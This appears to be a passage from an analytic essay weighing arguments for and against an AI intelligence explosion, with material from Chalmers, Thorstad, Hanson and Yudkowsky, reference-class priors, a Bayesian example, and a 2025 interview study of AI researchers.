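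One reply is that the claim isn't so extraordinary. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts Thorstad's general principle but argues that "transformative AI" within a few decades is less surprising than it seems. In a later email, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he adds that the simplest extrapolations of economic growth imply a singularity, or at least a new growth mode, this century. But Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. That doesn't require returns to research to stay above 1 over dozens of doublings, so his reply is better support for large economic change than for a sustained software explosion.

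Thorstad also rejects the premise that history shows accelerating growth. In the comments on Harris's summary of his paper, he distinguishes accelerating growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, in which the rate rises to a higher level and stays there. He thinks the economy has only ever shown the second kind. The data from early periods are too poor to settle this.

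Some defenders think the sceptics are the ones predicting a break with the past. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* puts the odds of explosive growth at about 60 percent, because such growth would follow if current trends in AI continued at anything like their present rates. However, one of those trends is the growth of training compute, and a software explosion would have to happen without more chips.

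### What Turing's example can show

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defends the "proportionality thesis" that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing others. The thesis implies that a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. This comparison is one piece of evidence that Thorstad finds inadequate.

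As Thorstad objects, one early success can't show that the thesis holds over many cycles. To see roughly how much this matters, suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, one of the definitions Chalmers considers, and the first gain is 10 percent. The table shows what happens if later gains are slightly smaller.

| Gain in each generation | Total improvement |
|---|---|
| Always 10 percent | 100-fold after 49 generations, and still growing |
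| Shrinks by 2 percent each time (10, 9.8, 9.6 ...) | Levels off at about 130-fold |
| Shrinks by 3 percent each time (10, 9.7, 9.4 ...) | Levels off at about 26-fold |
| Shrinks by 5 percent each time (10, 9.5, 9.0 ...) | Levels off at about 7-fold |
| Halves each time (10, 5, 2.5 ...) | Levels off at about 1.2-fold |

The thesis doesn't have to be exactly true, since gains that shrink by 2 percent each time still lead to superintelligence. Chalmers similarly argues that the thesis might only need to hold for a limited number of steps, such as 100. But after one generation, the gain would be 9.8 percent on the way to a 130-fold total and 9.5 percent on the way to a 7-fold total. A single observation couldn't reveal that difference, especially one as imprecise as the example of Turing.

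Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing intelligence in the argument with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. The example still doesn't fit, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. This change also leaves open how much the other abilities people care about would improve along with programming.

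In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument and regrets that none of the 26 commentaries he is answering focused on the proportionality thesis. He also offers a fallback argument that doesn't need the thesis. Even if AI systems never became much cleverer than people, they could become much faster and more numerous. A system that did in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any human. This is the strongest reply to Thorstad, because engineers already know how to copy programs and speed them up. But it describes the same process as the "labour explosion" in the growth models, so it depends on the same unsettled estimates of r.

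A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. If we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, that person could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10 percent better won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and human brains can learn only so much. AI may not share those limits, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish that an explosion would follow. We have to measure how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next one.

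### Hanson and Yudkowsky

If the direct evidence is thin, the prior matters more. How to choose that prior was a central issue in Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. But Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and judged that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

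Hanson compared self-improving AI with earlier sets of tools, in which people used each tool to improve the others. His main example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

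Yudkowsky found the comparison between a mouse and a self-improving AI astonishing. He argued that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first Moon rocket because they understand each part precisely. Many building projects have run late, so past results are a better guide to a new one than a detailed plan. But if the underlying causes change, people will only argue about which past cases are similar. They then have to reason about the causes directly, and can expect only rough conclusions.

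Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to illustrate how one can predict an event without a precedent. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because one knows how the poison affects the connection between nerves and muscles. The second prediction would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He thought the only event comparable to self-improving AI was the appearance of the first molecule that copied itself, which nobody could have predicted from earlier trends, although its atoms behaved as atoms always had.

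Hanson replied that all reasoning about new things relies on abstractions, which keep some features and ignore others. The weight of a hammer's head affects how hard it hits, for example, but its colour doesn't. He argued that economists had tested their abstractions on many cases over decades, whereas hardly anyone but Yudkowsky had used Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category already assumes most of what Hanson wanted to prove.

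The growth models discussed earlier combine Hanson's approach with Yudkowsky's. Jones's equation is one of Hanson's well-tested abstractions, and letting software supply the researchers is the kind of causal change Yudkowsky had in mind. The models also show why Yudkowsky's method is not enough by itself. He said he could use it to conclude that progress should speed up, but not by how much. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, and his method is too rough to determine that.

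### Three classes, very different priors

Reference classes are also a problem because different classes give different answers. The table gives rough priors from three candidates: technologies in general, changes in the economy's growth rate, and feedback processes that produce their own inputs. The last two each appear twice because they can be counted in more than one way.

| Reference class | What one counts | Rough prior |
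|---|---|---|
| Technologies in general | Large jumps in any one technology | 10 percent per century |
| Changes in economic growth, by the calendar | Farming and industry, in 10,000 years | 2 percent per century |
| Changes in economic growth, by doublings of output | A new mode after every nine to eleven doublings | 50 to 75 percent within about a century |
| Feedback processes, counted broadly | At most three world-changing cases among, say, 3,000 | 0.1 percent per case |
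| Feedback processes, counted narrowly | Two known cases, both of which took off | 75 percent per case |

The first prior is the earlier estimate of 0.1 percent a year, added up over a century. It is mainly relevant to a takeoff within days.

The economic priors differ because the economy now doubles much faster. At the rates given earlier, hunting lasted for about nine doublings and farming for about eleven. Industry has had about seven since 1820, so another change could be due within a few more. Hanson's estimate implies a 50 to 75 percent probability that the series would continue roughly as before. But a new growth mode could have causes other than self-improving AI. Hanson expected it to come from computer emulations of human brains.

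The broad count of feedback processes includes every set of tools where people have used each tool to improve the others. Hanson thought that no more than three had ever substantially changed world economic growth. The total of 3,000 is invented, and a different total would change the prior in proportion. The narrow count includes only processes that produce more of whatever does the improving, such as life and Kremer's loop of people, ideas and food. Both of these succeeded, and a standard rule for small samples, which adds one success and one failure before taking the success rate, gives 75 percent. This number deserves very little trust, since we know about these two cases only because they succeeded. Chemical cycles that died out on the early Earth left no record. Kremer's loop also took thousands of years to become fast and later broke down.

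The narrow reference class has the most relevant cases, but the broad ones have the most data, so priors of 0.1 percent and 50 percent are both defensible. Anyone who presents a single figure as *the* historical base rate has chosen a reference class without saying so.

### When a long record counts

Whatever the prior, the long record of technologies that did not explode should lower it only if an explosion could have appeared in that record. For example, lighting 200 matches safely in a kitchen without a gas leak does not show what would happen if someone lit a match in a kitchen with one.

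The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose we start with a 10 percent probability that self-improvement can ever cause a sustained explosion, and then look at 200 technologies, none of which exploded. If explosions can happen under ordinary conditions, suppose each technology had a 2 percent chance of one. The probability that all 200 would fail to explode is then 0.98^200, or 1.8 percent. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is:

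(0.10 × 0.018) ÷ (0.10 × 0.018 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.2 percent

If an explosion requires a technology that can do its own research, and none of the 200 technologies could, then the record would look the same whether or not explosions are possible, so the probability stays at 10 percent.

| Could an explosion have shown itself? | Chance of seeing none, if explosions are possible | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|
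| Yes, in all 200 technologies | 1.8 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Only in 10 of them | 82 percent | 8.3 percent |
| In none of them | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| Equally likely to be all or none | 51 percent | 5.4 percent |

The last row is probably closest to the position of someone new to this debate. If we think the record is as likely to be relevant as not, even an infinitely long record could only cut the probability by about half. More examples of ordinary technologies would hardly help. Finding out whether the missing condition matters would be more useful.

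The calculation covers only the absence of past explosions. The same record also includes measurements of how quickly research gets harder, which remain relevant if the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Critics can make a better argument from those measurements than from the lack of precedent alone.

### When "this time is different" is a fair reply

Every failed forecaster could have said that conditions had changed. I. J. Good expected superhuman machines too soon, and so did others. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021, partly by extrapolating hardware trends, and later disowned the estimate.

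An argument that conditions have changed is worth considering if it identifies the changed condition, gives a mechanism by which the change would alter the result, and predicts something measurable that would otherwise not happen. The argument for a software explosion can meet all three requirements, while the bare claim that intelligence is special meets none. The changed condition is that researchers become programs, and the mechanism is that better software lets the same chips run more of them. If the argument is right, efficiency gains should accelerate even if research compute stays the same.

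A commenter on Harris's summary asks what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would convince Thorstad. This measurement is a good candidate. If gains on fixed compute sped up over several generations of models, a low prior would no longer justify much confidence that an explosion won't happen. If AI did nearly all the research and the gains still slowed down, defenders of the explosion hypothesis would lose their main reason for setting aside the historical record.

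A claim that meets these requirements is testable, but it may still be false. Engelbart also identified a new condition (the computer), a mechanism (tools that help to build tools) and a measurable consequence (an ever more productive team), but the consequence didn't follow.

### What AI researchers think

Researchers who work on AI disagree about the same things. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

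Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet in 16 of the interviews, people cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Eleven people named compute as a possible limit, and five named data. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Many people therefore took recursive improvement seriously but doubted that it would lead to explosive growth.

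Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Academics described a culture of scepticism shaped by decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. A researcher with experience at a leading company recalled objections from earlier years and said "they just turned out to be false". Failed promises and failed objections are two more reference classes, and people in each group had seen one of them at first hand. Incentives may also play a part, since companies have to impress investors and academics have to satisfy reviewers.

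The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent took part. The team found some of the people it invited by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through professional contacts, including an AI safety training programme. This selection probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously. A single author developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted some of the answers. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that leads to exponential growth, which is weaker than growth that keeps accelerating.

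In 22 of the interviews, researchers named milestones or evidence that would considerably change their view. One wanted to see an AI system propose a new training method and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters. Another, at a large technology company, would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models became better at judging which research ideas are good, including in fields whose papers they had not trained on.
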